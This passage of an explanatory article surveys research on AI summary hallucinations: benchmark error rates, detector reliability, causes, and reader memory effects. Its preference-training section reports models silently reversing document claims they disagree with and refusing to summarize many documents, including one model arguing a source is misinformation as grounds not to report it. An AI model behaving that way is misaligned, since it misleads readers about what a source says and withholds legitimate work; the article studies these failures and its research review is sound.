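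Williams also cites a much lower rate from a study by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in a test of medical summarization and found hallucinations in 1.47%. They classed 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning the error could affect a patient's diagnosis or care.

### Why the rates disagree

The table compares the tests that produce an error rate.

| Test | What counts as one case | Who or what checks | Lowest error rate |
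|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara | A whole summary | A trained classifier | 3.3% |
| Cheng and colleagues | A whole response | Two language models | 25.8% |
| Tamber and colleagues, RAGTruth articles | A whole summary | A language model with human examples | 6.7% |
| Tamber and colleagues, FaithBench articles | A whole summary | A language model with human examples | 25% |
| Asgari and colleagues | A sentence | Clinicians | 1.47% |

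The same model can get very different results on different tests. Gemini 3 Pro fails 13.6% of the time on Vectara's test and 31.0% of the time on FACTS Grounding, although both tests use documents of up to 32,000 tokens.

Part of that gap may come from refusals and evasions. Vectara leaves refusals out of its calculation, so a model that declined the articles it was most likely to get wrong would look better than it is. To limit this, Vectara publishes how often each model answers and kept models that answered less than 95% of the time out of its chart of the top 25. But a model in the chart could still have declined up to 5% of the 7,700 articles, or 385, and errors on those could have more than doubled a rate of 3.3%. Cheng and colleagues count evasive responses as failures, and Tamber and colleagues count it as a failure when a model doesn't produce a meaningful summary.

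Longer and harder sources also raise error rates. Vectara's earlier collection had 1,000 articles with a median length of about 217 words, according to Tamber and colleagues, and the leading models had similar scores near the top. Error rates were much higher on the new collection, where models made more errors on complex articles than on simple ones, and generally more on long articles than on short ones. A model's error rate on short news stories is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle a long committee report.

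Benign additions also affect the rates. Vectara's prompt forbids outside knowledge, so these additions count as errors. It also forbids inference, which rules out even faithful statements such as "Most of those surveyed were in favour". FaithJudge treats benign additions inconsistently. Of 84 summaries that human annotators had labelled benign, it flagged 34 as unfaithful.

The choice of judge can matter more than any of this. Tamber and colleagues had three language models judge the same 511 responses by OpenAI's o3-mini, which included summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of businesses. Gemini 2.0 Flash found errors in 29 of them (6%), o3-mini itself in 64 (13%), and Llama 4 Maverick in 94 (18%). The judges agreed much more on which models were best, so such tests are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often any one model makes errors.

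### From sentences to summaries

A rate per sentence always looks better than a rate per summary. Suppose each sentence has a 2% chance of containing an error, and errors are independent, so that one wrong sentence makes another no more or less likely. The chance that all ten sentences of a summary are faithful is then 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.82. The other 18% of summaries have at least one error. For an error rate of p per sentence and a summary of n sentences, the share of summaries with an error is:

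1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With the clinicians' figure of 1.47%, the formula gives 13.8% for ten-sentence summaries, almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% on Vectara's leaderboard. The published figures of 1.47% and 13.6% could therefore reflect nearly the same error rate per sentence, even though one is about nine times the other.

Real errors are probably not independent, because a model that misunderstands a document may get several sentences wrong. If errors cluster, fewer summaries are affected. With a 2% error rate per sentence, only 2% of summaries would have an error if every faulty summary were wrong in all ten sentences. The share would reach its upper limit of 20% if no summary had more than one error, and independent errors would give a share close to that, about 18%.

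Counting whole summaries also penalizes models that write longer ones. If each sentence has a 2% chance of containing an error, a five-sentence summary has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one, and a twenty-sentence summary has a 33% chance. Vectara lists each model's average summary length next to its error rate, and both matter when comparing models.

### How good the checkers are

In 2024, Bao and colleagues published FaithBench, on which even the best detectors were near 50% accurate, little better than guessing. But they had used some of the same detectors to select the hard cases.

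Tamber and colleagues later tested a wider range of detectors on FaithBench and three other collections. They left out the benign and questionable cases, which made the task easier. The best balanced accuracy on FaithBench was o3-mini's 68.8%, and no method averaged as much as 78% across the four collections. The open version of HHEM scored 52.6% on FaithBench when it judged whole summaries. HHEM is made by Vectara, where most of the researchers worked. The commercial version behind the new leaderboard may well be better, but Vectara's announcement gives no error rate for it.

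With its human examples, FaithJudge scored 84% on FaithBench. It missed 74 of the 396 summaries with unwanted errors and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones. Compared with the human annotators' ranking of ten models, it put 6 of the 45 possible pairs in the wrong order, while the HHEM leaderboard got 16 wrong. But FaithJudge needs summaries of the same article that people have already annotated. It can therefore help someone choose a model, but it can't check that model's summary of a new document, such as a new set of council minutes.

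The judges for FACTS Grounding are also unreliable on individual responses. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses. The precision and recall they report imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 responses that people had rated ungrounded and wrongly failed 42 of the 252 that people had accepted. GPT-5 caught 46 of the ungrounded responses but wrongly failed 69 of the accepted ones.

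If those rates held on the leaderboard, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score about 78%, roughly 4 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2%. The sample is small, and the judges may treat other models' responses differently. Even so, the 74.2% score is not proof that the best model invents something in a quarter of its responses.

Small classifiers can do worse on specialist text. In Williams's study, the classifier's scores had essentially no correlation with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims (−0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Williams attributes this to claims that sound plausible and don't contradict the trial record, which the classifier may therefore accept. That would be a classifier error, because a passage can be compatible with a claim without entailing it. Another possible reason is that the classifier gave low scores to almost everything. The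 average entailment score was between 0.16 and 0.25 for all three models, which leaves little room to distinguish good sentences from bad ones.

All these comparisons treat human labels as the correct answers, but those labels can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that people often label a whole summary faithful when only most of its sentences are. The share of "faithful" summaries in which all five of their language models marked some sentence as unfaithful ranged from 2% in one collection to 40% in another. The models also made mistakes. The best of them disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, and the worst on up to 29%. But when the models unanimously marked a sentence as unfaithful, review usually confirmed it.

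If a long summary is labeled faithful despite one bad sentence, a detector that also passes the summary will score better against that label than a strict detector that catches the error. Zhang and colleagues found that people had also passed some individual sentences that contained an unsupported part. Labeling each sentence is therefore better than labeling the whole summary, but people can still miss a lost qualifier or a wrong date.

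Atasoy and colleagues tested older labels more directly, using two collections of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. They selected cases where GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the original label did not all agree, and two people reviewed 141 of them. When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases from QAGS-C (71%) and 55 of 63 from SummEval (87%).

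The reviewers agreed with the models in 43 of the 44 cases where the models found an error in a summary labeled "faithful", compared with 27 of the 40 where the models cleared a summary labeled unfaithful. Of those 43 summaries, 34 came from SummEval, where a "faithful" label means that three expert annotators all gave the summary top marks for consistency. The reviewers still thought these summaries contained errors.

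The reviewers were two of the paper's authors, and they saw the old label and the models' reasons before deciding, so those reasons may have swayed them. But each objection cited particular words that they could check in the article, and persuasion alone probably doesn't explain 43 of the 44 cases. It is more likely that the original annotators missed real errors, and that some detectors have been marked wrong for finding them.

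## Why models write what the source does not say

A model summarizing a document has the whole text in its input, so missing information can't explain most of its errors. Researchers have looked for causes in the examples models learn from, the knowledge they store, the length of the texts, the answers developers reward, and the reasoning some models write before they answer.

### Learning from summaries that add things

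Until a few years ago, developers usually made a summarizer by training a model on documents paired with human-written summaries. For a document x and a human summary with tokens y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The training loss falls whenever the model gives more probability to the words of the human summary, whether or not the document supports them. Suppose many summaries of articles about bridges give a construction date that the articles leave out. With no date in the articles to copy, the model can only learn that a year tends to follow "built in". It may then supply a year when it summarizes the committee record.

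In the BBC collection that Maynez and colleagues used, about three quarters of the journalists' summaries contained unsupported material, and the models' summaries did so about as often. A model that imitated the journalists perfectly would add such material at about the same rate, but the similar rates don't prove that the training examples caused the models' errors.

Large models learn to summarize differently. They first learn to predict text from a very large collection, then learn to imitate good answers to many kinds of request, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Preference training usually follows. If the example answers contain unsupported details, the models could still learn to add such details to their summaries. Outsiders can rarely check the examples because most companies keep them private.

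Examples in a prompt might also make summaries less faithful. Yuan and Zhang found this effect for some reasoning strategies when the prompt included two sample summaries, though the reasoning models stayed about as faithful or improved slightly. Current models don't depend on one flawed collection of news summaries, so its flaws probably explain few of the errors that people see today.

### Stored knowledge against the source

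A language model has many layers, each with attention heads and a feed-forward network that both affect which token comes next. The attention heads bring information from earlier tokens, including the source, to the position where the model predicts the next token. The feed-forward network then processes that position alone, using what the model learned in training.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) describes two ways a model can fail to use its source text, citing experiments by Sun and colleagues. Some attention heads don't carry the text forward, and some feed-forward layers overwrite it with stored knowledge. If the model loses the words "up to" from the committee record, for instance, it may write about the cost the way people usually do.

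In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the attention path directly by isolating the part of each attention update that came from the source. This let them remove or strengthen that part without changing the prompt. They took real errors from the RAGTruth collection and had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters continue from the words just before each unsupported fact. The models chose the supported fact about 62% of the time with the source's contribution intact, and 8% to 14% of the time when it was removed.

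For the cases where the models still chose wrongly, the researchers measured how far the right token was from winning:

margin = log P(supported token) − log P(most probable other token)

The typical margin was −5.4, so the wrong token was about 220 times as probable as the supported one. Adding the source's contribution at four times its normal strength made the supported token the top choice in 32.5% of these cases, while a random change of the same size did so in 5%. So in roughly a third of the cases, the right information had reached that point in the model but was too weak to determine the word. Amplifying it up to 16 times corrected hardly any more cases, so the remaining errors probably need another explanation.

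Chen and colleagues also worked out where in the model the source has its effect. To a first approximation, a layer's effect on a token's score is the product of three factors:

- how much the source changes the layer's attention output
- how sensitive the score is to changes there
- how closely the change points in the direction that would raise the score

The source barely changes the early layers, and changes in the last layers have little effect on the score, so most of the effect comes from the middle to late layers. Effects in opposite directions cancel out. A source can therefore clearly change a model's internal state without determining the next word.

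Outsiders can't inspect the internals of GPT or Claude in this way, but they can test how those models behave. Jeripity Venkata asked five recent models 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film, and put a sentence with a false answer before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time. When the models had first answered from memory, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

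Under that second condition, the models were less likely to follow a false sentence about a well-known subject than about an obscure one. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence for 84.6% of the least-known subjects and 53.8% of the best-known. The models followed the sentence nearly every time when the prompt told them to use only the document, but 6% to 71% of the time when it told them to use their own knowledge.

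This is mostly encouraging for summaries, because a request to summarize is close to an instruction to use only the document. But in each of these questions, one prominent sentence conflicts with one stored fact. Summarizing a long report involves hundreds of small choices, and in many of them the source gives no information or differs only slightly from what the model would predict. A model that has already written a wrong sentence may also be in a similar position to one that has committed to an answer.

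Models are especially likely to get a detail wrong when it goes against a common association. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. In one setting, models from four developers chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of 2,925 questions. The models often answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact separately.

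Hu and colleagues explain this by how often words occur together in training text. A physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" can't be Einstein, but "special relativity" occurs with Einstein's name so often that a model may answer "Einstein" anyway. Their proof that the common association wins assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative likelihood of the two candidates. This is a strong assumption, since a source is meant to change it. The proof describes when such errors can happen, but the test results are better evidence of how often they do. Summaries are at risk because negations and conditions are often the least expected words in a sentence.

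### The middle of the source and the end of the summary

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, studied summaries by models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on six collections of texts, whose average input lengths ranged from about 800 to 88,000 words. The summaries were often most faithful to the beginning and end of the input and least faithful to the middle. In other cases, they were more faithful to the beginning than to the rest.

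The researchers then changed the order of the documents. Summaries became less faithful when the most important documents were in the middle. Adding more documents also lowered faithfulness at first, but beyond a certain length faithfulness rose again as the models focused on the end. Models probably make less use of text in the middle, so they have less information to draw on when they write about it.

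Models that check summaries are also less accurate when the relevant text is in the middle of a document. Wan and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge chemistry-paper summaries in which people had already marked the errors. Its balanced accuracy was 63.4% with the papers' sections in their original order and 57.4% with the most relevant sections in the middle. Automatic checks may therefore be least reliable for the middle of a document, where summaries are most likely to be wrong.

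The problem may be shrinking, since GPT-5 showed the weakest such effect in Cunningham and colleagues' study of parliamentary debates. Summarizing each speech separately helped in that study, but Wan and colleagues found that summarizing in parts and merging the results made summaries less faithful. These results could both be right, because Cunningham and colleagues' score is higher for summaries that include every speaker, while Wan and colleagues tried to remove the effect of how much each document contributed.

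Errors also depend on position in the summary. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four small models write long summaries, up to 30% of the length of the source. They scored each fact with an entailment classifier, then divided each summary into five equal parts and averaged the scores in each part.

For Wikipedia articles of 8,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's faithfulness score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth of the summary to 0.61 in the last. On medical papers, it fell below 0.5 at the end of the longest summaries. Mistral-7B was mostly an exception, since at six of the eight source lengths tested, the last fifth of its summaries was at least as faithful as the average of the rest.

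Yang and colleagues used news articles to check whether scores fall simply because summaries end with less important or more general statements, which are harder to match to a passage. The scores of human-written summaries dipped in the middle but recovered by the end, while Llama's kept falling.

The researchers also found that Llama gave nearly four times as much attention to the last sentence of its own summary as to the first or middle one, while Mistral spread its attention evenly. They suspect that models rely more on their own text and less on the source as a summary grows. Comparing two models can't establish this, because the models differ in many other ways.

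Possible fixes had mixed results. Llama scored 0.64 on the last fifth of its summaries of 7,000-token articles. Summarizing the articles in chunks and merging the results raised this to 0.75. A method meant to strengthen the source's influence during generation improved the first four fifths but left the last at 0.64. All four models were small or inexpensive and dated from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current systems. A reader who has time to check only part of a long summary would still benefit from checking the end.

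### Rewarding the wrong answer

In preference training, a model learns to produce answers that people or other models rate higher. In one common method, direct preference optimization, developers collect pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better, and adjust the model to make the better answer more probable relative to the other.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, studied how this affects summaries of documents that make false or offensive claims. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents. The documents in each pair were identical except for one claim, presented as the conclusion of a large research study. In one pair, the first document concludes that infants should sleep on their backs, which models have learned is correct, and the second concludes that they should sleep on their stomachs.

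The researchers had 22 checkpoints, or saved versions of models, summarize each document in one sentence. Another language model, Qwen-2.5 32B, judged whether the summary reported the claim as written. A faithful summary with a separate note of disagreement also passed. The main measure was the difference between two rates:

gap = share faithful when the model agrees − share faithful when it disagrees

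The gap in faithful reporting between claims a model agreed with and other claims ranged from 3.8 points, for a small model trained without safety data, to 32.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully reported 99.0% of the claims it agreed with and 66.7% of the others. GPT-4o had a gap of 20.5 points. The average gap across all checkpoints was 30.7 points on safety topics, such as health and prejudice, 16.8 on facts and mathematics, and close to zero on contested political, moral and scientific questions, where a model has no firm answer.

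Two openly published model families, Tulu-3 and OLMo-3, include checkpoints from different stages of training. This table shows the gap in points at each stage. The final versions also went through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
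| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The errors also became harder to notice. When Tulu-3 70B summarized false or offensive claims on safety topics, preference training cut its share of faithful summaries from 90.9% to 36.3%. Its share of silent reversals, in which the summary reports the opposite of the document without warning, rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. In one of GPT-4o's reversals, the document claimed that nuclear radiation causes immediate death at any dose, but the summary described the study as "refuting" that claim.

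The gap alone doesn't show how often a model misleads its readers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest gap but silently reversed only 1.3% of the claims on safety topics. It refused to summarize 46.6% of them, which is unhelpful but obvious to the reader. GPT-4o had a smaller gap but silently reversed 14.5% of them.

Zahraei and colleagues propose that preference training has this effect because raters mark down faithful summaries of harmful claims, and models generalize from this. To test the role of safety training, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without the safety examples. Removing the examples narrowed the gap on safety topics from 40.4 points to 32.9. They call safety training a primary driver of the problem on safety topics, but more than four fifths of the gap remained without it. On facts and mathematics, the gap grew from 20.8 points to 25.0.

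The same study also examined the Tulu 3 reward model, which scores answers the way raters might. It scored the faithful answer higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions and 78.6% on safety topics, but only 23.1% on plain factual falsehoods, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth. Developers usually want a model to avoid repeating falsehoods, and rewarding this may also lead it to avoid them in summaries, where it should report what the source says even when the source is wrong.

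Telling 15 models to report only what the document states, and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgment, made ten of them more faithful on claims they disagreed with. One stayed the same and four became less faithful. GPT-4o rose from 78.6% to 96.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 66.7% to 75.5%. Gemma-3 12B fell from 86.7% to 80.1%. It had often reported the claim and added a separate warning, which the instruction ruled out. Asking for a near-verbatim copy of the conclusion narrowed the gap for most of the open models but widened Claude's to 45.4 points.

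Changing which answers are rewarded in training looks more promising. When Zahraei and colleagues repeated the preference training of Tulu-3 8B with faithful summaries marked as the better answers, the model's gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7. They did not test whether this made the model less safe or less capable.

Preference training can make a model follow its source more closely as well as less closely. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) used direct preference optimization to reward answers that copy heavily from a document. With 365 training samples, Llama-3.1-8B reached 92.6% accuracy on questions about documents with false content, compared with 68.1% for the best alternative they tried on that model. Their analysis suggests that the training mainly reduced the model's reliance on stored knowledge.

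The documents in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* are artificial and make false claims sound as authoritative as possible. The researchers also tested seven models on 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. Silent reversals almost disappeared, occurring in only two of 4,592 responses. When simply asked for a summary, the models still failed to report 37% to 46% of the posts faithfully, mostly because they hedged.

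Even that rate should be interpreted with care, because the judge's instructions count phrases such as "according to the document" as hedging. Many editors would call that good attribution, especially when the source is a stranger's post about vaccines. Five people who labelled 100 summaries agreed closely with the judge, but they used the same rules. The results also exclude the newest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, because they returned empty or unusable output.

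Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 66.7% of the time here, compared with 99.1% in Jeripity Venkata's test. The topics probably account for much of the difference, since naming the wrong director for a film is harmless. Scoring may also contribute, because Jeripity Venkata looked for the false name in the answer, so an answer that gave the name and then corrected it could have counted as following the document.

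Most council business is more like the film questions than the health claims, because a model has no strong prior about, for example, whether Okafor opposed the bridge repair. The risk is greater for records of public hearings, where a resident may say something false about vaccines or offensive about a minority. The minutes must show what that person said, so a summary that reverses it would be a serious error.

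### Reasoning before writing

Intermediate reasoning could remind a model of a condition on page 40, but it could also introduce a mistake that the summary then repeats.

Yuan and Zhang give the example of a guide to cutting vegetables, which recommends sticks of 2 to 3 inches for cooking and allows longer ones for eating raw. When the model summarized the guide in chunks and then combined the summaries, it gave 2 to 3 inches as the length for all the sticks. The model kept the condition when it was simply asked for a summary. GPT-5 also kept it.

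In their tests, GPT-5 had the best average scores on both automatic measures of faithfulness. People also rated it the most faithful of the five systems they assessed. Yet GPT-5 was one of the reasoning models with error rates above 10% on Vectara's leaderboard, far behind the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

These results are compatible, partly because the comparison models differed. Yuan and Zhang compared GPT-5 with two earlier OpenAI reasoning models and with GPT-4.1 under various prompts, so GPT-5 could be the most faithful of those and still be less faithful than a Google model they didn't test. The documents also differed. Yuan and Zhang used 100 from each of eight collections, and even the scientific papers averaged only about 6,500 tokens, while Vectara's articles are as long as 32,000.

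Length may add to the difference. People rated GPT-5 the least concise of the five systems, and longer summaries have more chances to fail a test that gives one verdict per summary. If errors are independent, a model with errors in 1% of its sentences will have at least one error in 11% of its twelve-sentence summaries, while a model with errors in 1.5% of its sentences will have at least one in 7% of its five-sentence summaries. The first model would rank lower even though a smaller share of its sentences contain errors.

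When Yuan and Zhang raised GPT-5's reasoning setting from minimal to high, its faithfulness scores fell on all three collections they tried. Because the model stayed the same, this is better evidence about the effect of reasoning than GPT-5's good results are. Those results may have causes other than reasoning, since GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in many other ways and stays fairly close to the wording of the source.

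Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were less consistent. On scientific papers, one faithfulness score was 0.88 without reasoning, 0.98 with a reasoning budget of 256 tokens and 0.75 with 1,024. The other score was highest with the largest budget. With 100 papers and two conflicting scores, it's hard to say whether the extra reasoning helped.

What a model reasons about also seems to matter. When Zahraei and colleagues asked models to think step by step about what a document claimed before summarizing it, the gap widened for 17 of the 22 checkpoints. Llama-3.1-70B's grew from 26.1 points to 40.7. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap hardly changed, but only because its summaries became less faithful in both conditions, reporting 10.3% of the claims it disagreed with and 42.4% of those it agreed with.

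In about 65% of its reasoning on the false or offensive claims, Claude argued that the document was misinformation or otherwise untrustworthy, then used this as a reason not to report the claim. Judging whether a claim is true is a different task from reporting it. On the real social media posts, the same kind of request to think made all seven models more faithful and lowered the average failure rate from 41% to 31%. Asking a model to find the passages behind each sentence might be safer than just asking it to think, but these experiments didn't compare the two.

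### What better models may not fix

Some of these causes should matter less as models improve. Flawed collections of reference summaries have already lost most of their influence, and recent models nearly always follow a single clear passage that contradicts what they learned in training. Position effects will probably weaken too if developers keep improving how models handle long texts.

The effects of preference training may not follow that pattern. In the Llama 3.1 family, the gap was 7.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 26.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter model. A larger model may recognize false claims more reliably and also learn more thoroughly whatever its training rewards. If raters prefer answers that correct a harmful document, greater ability alone won't make a model report that document as written. Developers would have to reward faithful reporting and check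 how this affects safety. Longer reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem either.

These experiments also do little to explain overstatement, a common fault that Singha Roy and colleagues found even in GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Raters may prefer a clear, confident conclusion to one with several qualifications. If so, preference training could teach models to drop a "may" when summarizing an ordinary committee record, but none of these studies tested that.

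## Why readers seldom notice the errors

Readers can find a summary's errors by comparing it with the source, which takes a minute for a five-sentence committee record. But people usually ask for a summary because the source is long, and checking the summary means doing the reading they hoped to avoid.

### The cost of checking

Suppose a resident has a two-page summary of a 200-page hearing transcript, with 300 words on each page. At an assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, the summary takes about two and a half minutes to read and the transcript takes four hours. A full check therefore takes about 100 times as long as reading the summary, plus time for rereading and for comparing each page with the summary's 30 or so sentences.

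Searching the transcript is quicker than reading it when a summary sentence contains a name or a figure, but a search often fails with paraphrases. Someone who searches for "put off" won't find "deferred". If a search finds nothing, the statement could be invented, or the transcript could use other words.

Spot checks also miss many errors. If 2 of the 30 sentences are wrong, a reader who checks three at random has a 19% chance of picking a wrong one. The reader would have to check nine for a better-than-even chance, and without links may have to search most of the transcript to find support for them.

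Most full checks would also find no errors. Gemini 3 Pro had an error rate of 13.6% on Vectara's leaderboard, which used documents much shorter than this transcript. At that rate, someone who checked every summary and caught every error would read for about 29 hours per faulty summary found. Few people would keep that up, and for any one summary, skipping the check is often sensible.

The same problem affects people who use a model to draft summaries for others. *ReLay* (2026) cites research in which medical writers spent an average of more than 165 minutes on a plain-language summary, and drafting with a language model cut that by over 40%, or a little more than an hour. A writer who already knows the source can keep most of the time saved, but one who has to read 200 pages to check the draft will spend several times that long reading.

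If each of the 30 sentences had a link to a 100-word passage, reading all the passages would take 12 minutes.

### Errors that read like their neighbours

A reader with little time might check only the sentences that look doubtful. Here is part of another summary of the committee record:

> Officer Lind said the bridge repair may cost up to £4 million. Of 40 residents surveyed, 28 were in favour.

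The second figure is wrong, since 26 residents were in favour, but nothing in the sentence suggests an error. A person who had missed the number might have left a gap or written "about 28?". A model produces each word by the same process whether or not the source supports it, so a wrong figure is usually written in the same grammatical, confident prose as a right one.

Some errors make a sentence easier to read. "The repair will cost £4 million" is shorter and more direct than "The repair may cost up to £4 million". Details such as doses and time limits, which Peters and Chin-Yee found missing from research summaries, also slow a reader down.

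Readers tend to like smoother summaries. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from various scientific and technical fields compared scientific summaries with versions simplified by a language model. They favoured the simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. Replacing technical terms such as "NP-hard" (a class of very difficult computing problems) with general phrases sometimes made the text less precise, and a reader who doesn't know the original term can't tell what was lost.

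Omissions are even harder to notice, because the summary contains no doubtful sentence to check. People notice them more easily when they have the source in front of them. In *Intelligent Semantic Matching (ISM) for Video Tutorial Search using Transformer Models* (2026), participants watched or skimmed short videos and read GPT-4's summaries of them. They rated the summaries highly, but 22 of their 69 comments mentioned missing points, missing details or a need for more explanation.

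### When the reviewer saw the event

Organizations rely on people's memory of an event, such as a meeting, when they ask a clerk or a police officer to approve a machine-written account of it. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested whether memory is good enough for this check.

ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite first summarized two 25-second animated clips. In both clips, a red car approaches a junction, turns right and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and meets the driver. The only important difference is the road sign, a stop sign in one clip and a yield sign in the other. Each model summarized each clip five times. The instructions were to write a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words, without speculation or invented facts.

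Each of the 20 summaries contained between 7 and 21 mistakes. On average, they left out 51.6% of the 19 central details the researchers had listed in advance. Nineteen of the summaries never mentioned that the car hit the pedestrian. Thirteen got at least one central detail wrong, and 12 added something that wasn't in the clip, such as extra pedestrians or vehicles. Someone who hadn't seen the clip would have read at least 300 words about traffic at a junction and would have had little reason to ask about a crash.

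These figures come from two clips and one prompt, so they are not general error rates for video, and they are even weaker evidence about text. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest error rate on Vectara's leaderboard of article summaries, but it left out the collision in at least nine of its ten summaries in this test.

The second part of the study analyzed data from 328 US adults who watched one of the clips and read a summary of it 24 to 48 hours later. The researchers had edited the summary so that some people read about the sign they had seen and others read about the wrong one. They told some participants that AI had written the text and others that a professional transcriber had. Everyone then answered 12 two-choice questions about the video.

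Of the people whose summary had the right sign, 83.6% identified the sign correctly, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary had the wrong one. Participants generally remembered the clip, answering an average of 91.4% of the other 11 questions correctly.

The researchers assigned the summaries at random, so the gap of 38.8 points implies that roughly four people in ten gave answers that depended on which summary they read. Some of them may have remembered the sign correctly until they read the summary, while others may never have noticed it and relied on the text. The test can't distinguish these cases. It also had no group whose summary left the sign out, so it doesn't show how well people would have remembered the sign unaided.

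Thinking that AI wrote the summary did not noticeably help readers. Among people who read about the wrong sign, 46.3% of those who thought AI had written the summary answered correctly, compared with 43.4% of those who thought a person had. The researchers also found no significant effect of trust in AI or of how often people used chatbots. As Khusainov (2026) notes in the Russian outlet *Medical Insider*, this does not prove that such attitudes never matter.

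The design closely follows a well-known 1978 study. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed slides of a car accident to 1,242 people in a series of experiments, then gave some of them misleading information about a stop or yield sign. The information impaired people's memory more when they received it just before the memory test than straight after the slides. This is a problem for reviewers, who typically read a summary immediately before deciding whether to approve it.

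Suppose the committee sets a vote for 12 May, and two days later a clerk who attended the meeting reads a summary that says 19 May. The clerk may now remember hearing "19 May" and approve the summary. Feeling certain is little protection. Drew (2026), in *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted*, describes psychologists who defend the reliability of eyewitness memory, but also reports that witnesses can believe contaminated memories as confidently as genuine ones. A reviewer would probably do better to write down the main points or return to the recording before reading the summary, though Sim and colleagues did not test either precaution.

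The researchers also planted the error in one of ChatGPT's better summaries. The experiment shows that a plausible mistake can affect what people remember, but it doesn't show how often models' own mistakes do. A witness might immediately be suspicious of a summary that never mentions a collision.

The results don't transfer directly to documents either. Most people who read a summary of a transcript have never read the transcript, so they have no memory of it to distort. Those who have can reread it, whereas the participants could not replay the clip.

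PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes a closer match, an experiment in which participants first read an article. They then read an honest or misleading AI summary of it, or discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and answered questions about what the article had contained. According to the MIT Media Lab, misinformation from chatbots in conversation produced more false recollections than misinformation in ordinary text. This misinformation was also deliberate, so the experiment can't show how readers respond to a model's accidental errors.

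### Trust in research summaries

Readers might be more careful if they could recognize machine-written text. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) studied 69 readers with some training in machine learning, most of whom had or were working towards a doctorate. The study used three abstracts for each of 150 machine-learning papers from before the release of ChatGPT: the original, the original edited by the small model Llama 3.1 8B, and a new abstract that Llama wrote from the rest of the paper.

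About half the readers had to guess how each abstract had been written. They were right in 35 of 98 cases, close to the one in three expected from random guessing. They recognized only 3 of the 33 abstracts that Llama had written from scratch, and thought 20 of them were written entirely by humans. One reader attributed such an abstract to "a well educated researcher who has a clear understanding of the problem". Others judged authorship by awkward phrasing or technical language, and often attributed a person's writing to a machine.

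The remaining readers knew how each abstract had been written. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average trust was 0.83 for edited abstracts, 0.78 for the originals and 0.54 for those written entirely by the model. They trusted the edited and original abstracts much more than readers who had to guess did. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure also raised trust in fully model-written abstracts, but that estimate rose only from 0.51 to 0.54.

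When readers saw all three versions together, 45% preferred the edited one, and the rest split about equally between the other two. The preference came from readers who knew who had written each version, 55% of whom chose the edited one. Readers who had to guess showed no clear preference.

The study measured readers' trust, not their ability to find errors. Readers saw a title and abstracts but not the papers, yet they had to rate statements such as "The abstract provides a clear summary of the results". Without the results, they could judge only whether the abstract seemed to summarize them well. Most people who read an abstract are in the same position. A reader who correctly identified a machine's style would still not know which sentence was wrong.

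Summaries can also affect people's decisions. In a study described in Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, participants said they would buy a product in about 84% of cases after reading positive AI summaries of reviews, compared with 52% after reading the original reviews. The study did not measure actual purchases. A person who reads only the summary cannot tell that it is more enthusiastic than the reviews.

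In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) found that people remembered more facts from AI-written summaries of historical events than from human-written ones. If clear writing makes facts easier to remember, it presumably makes errors easier to remember too.

### How an error stays in the file

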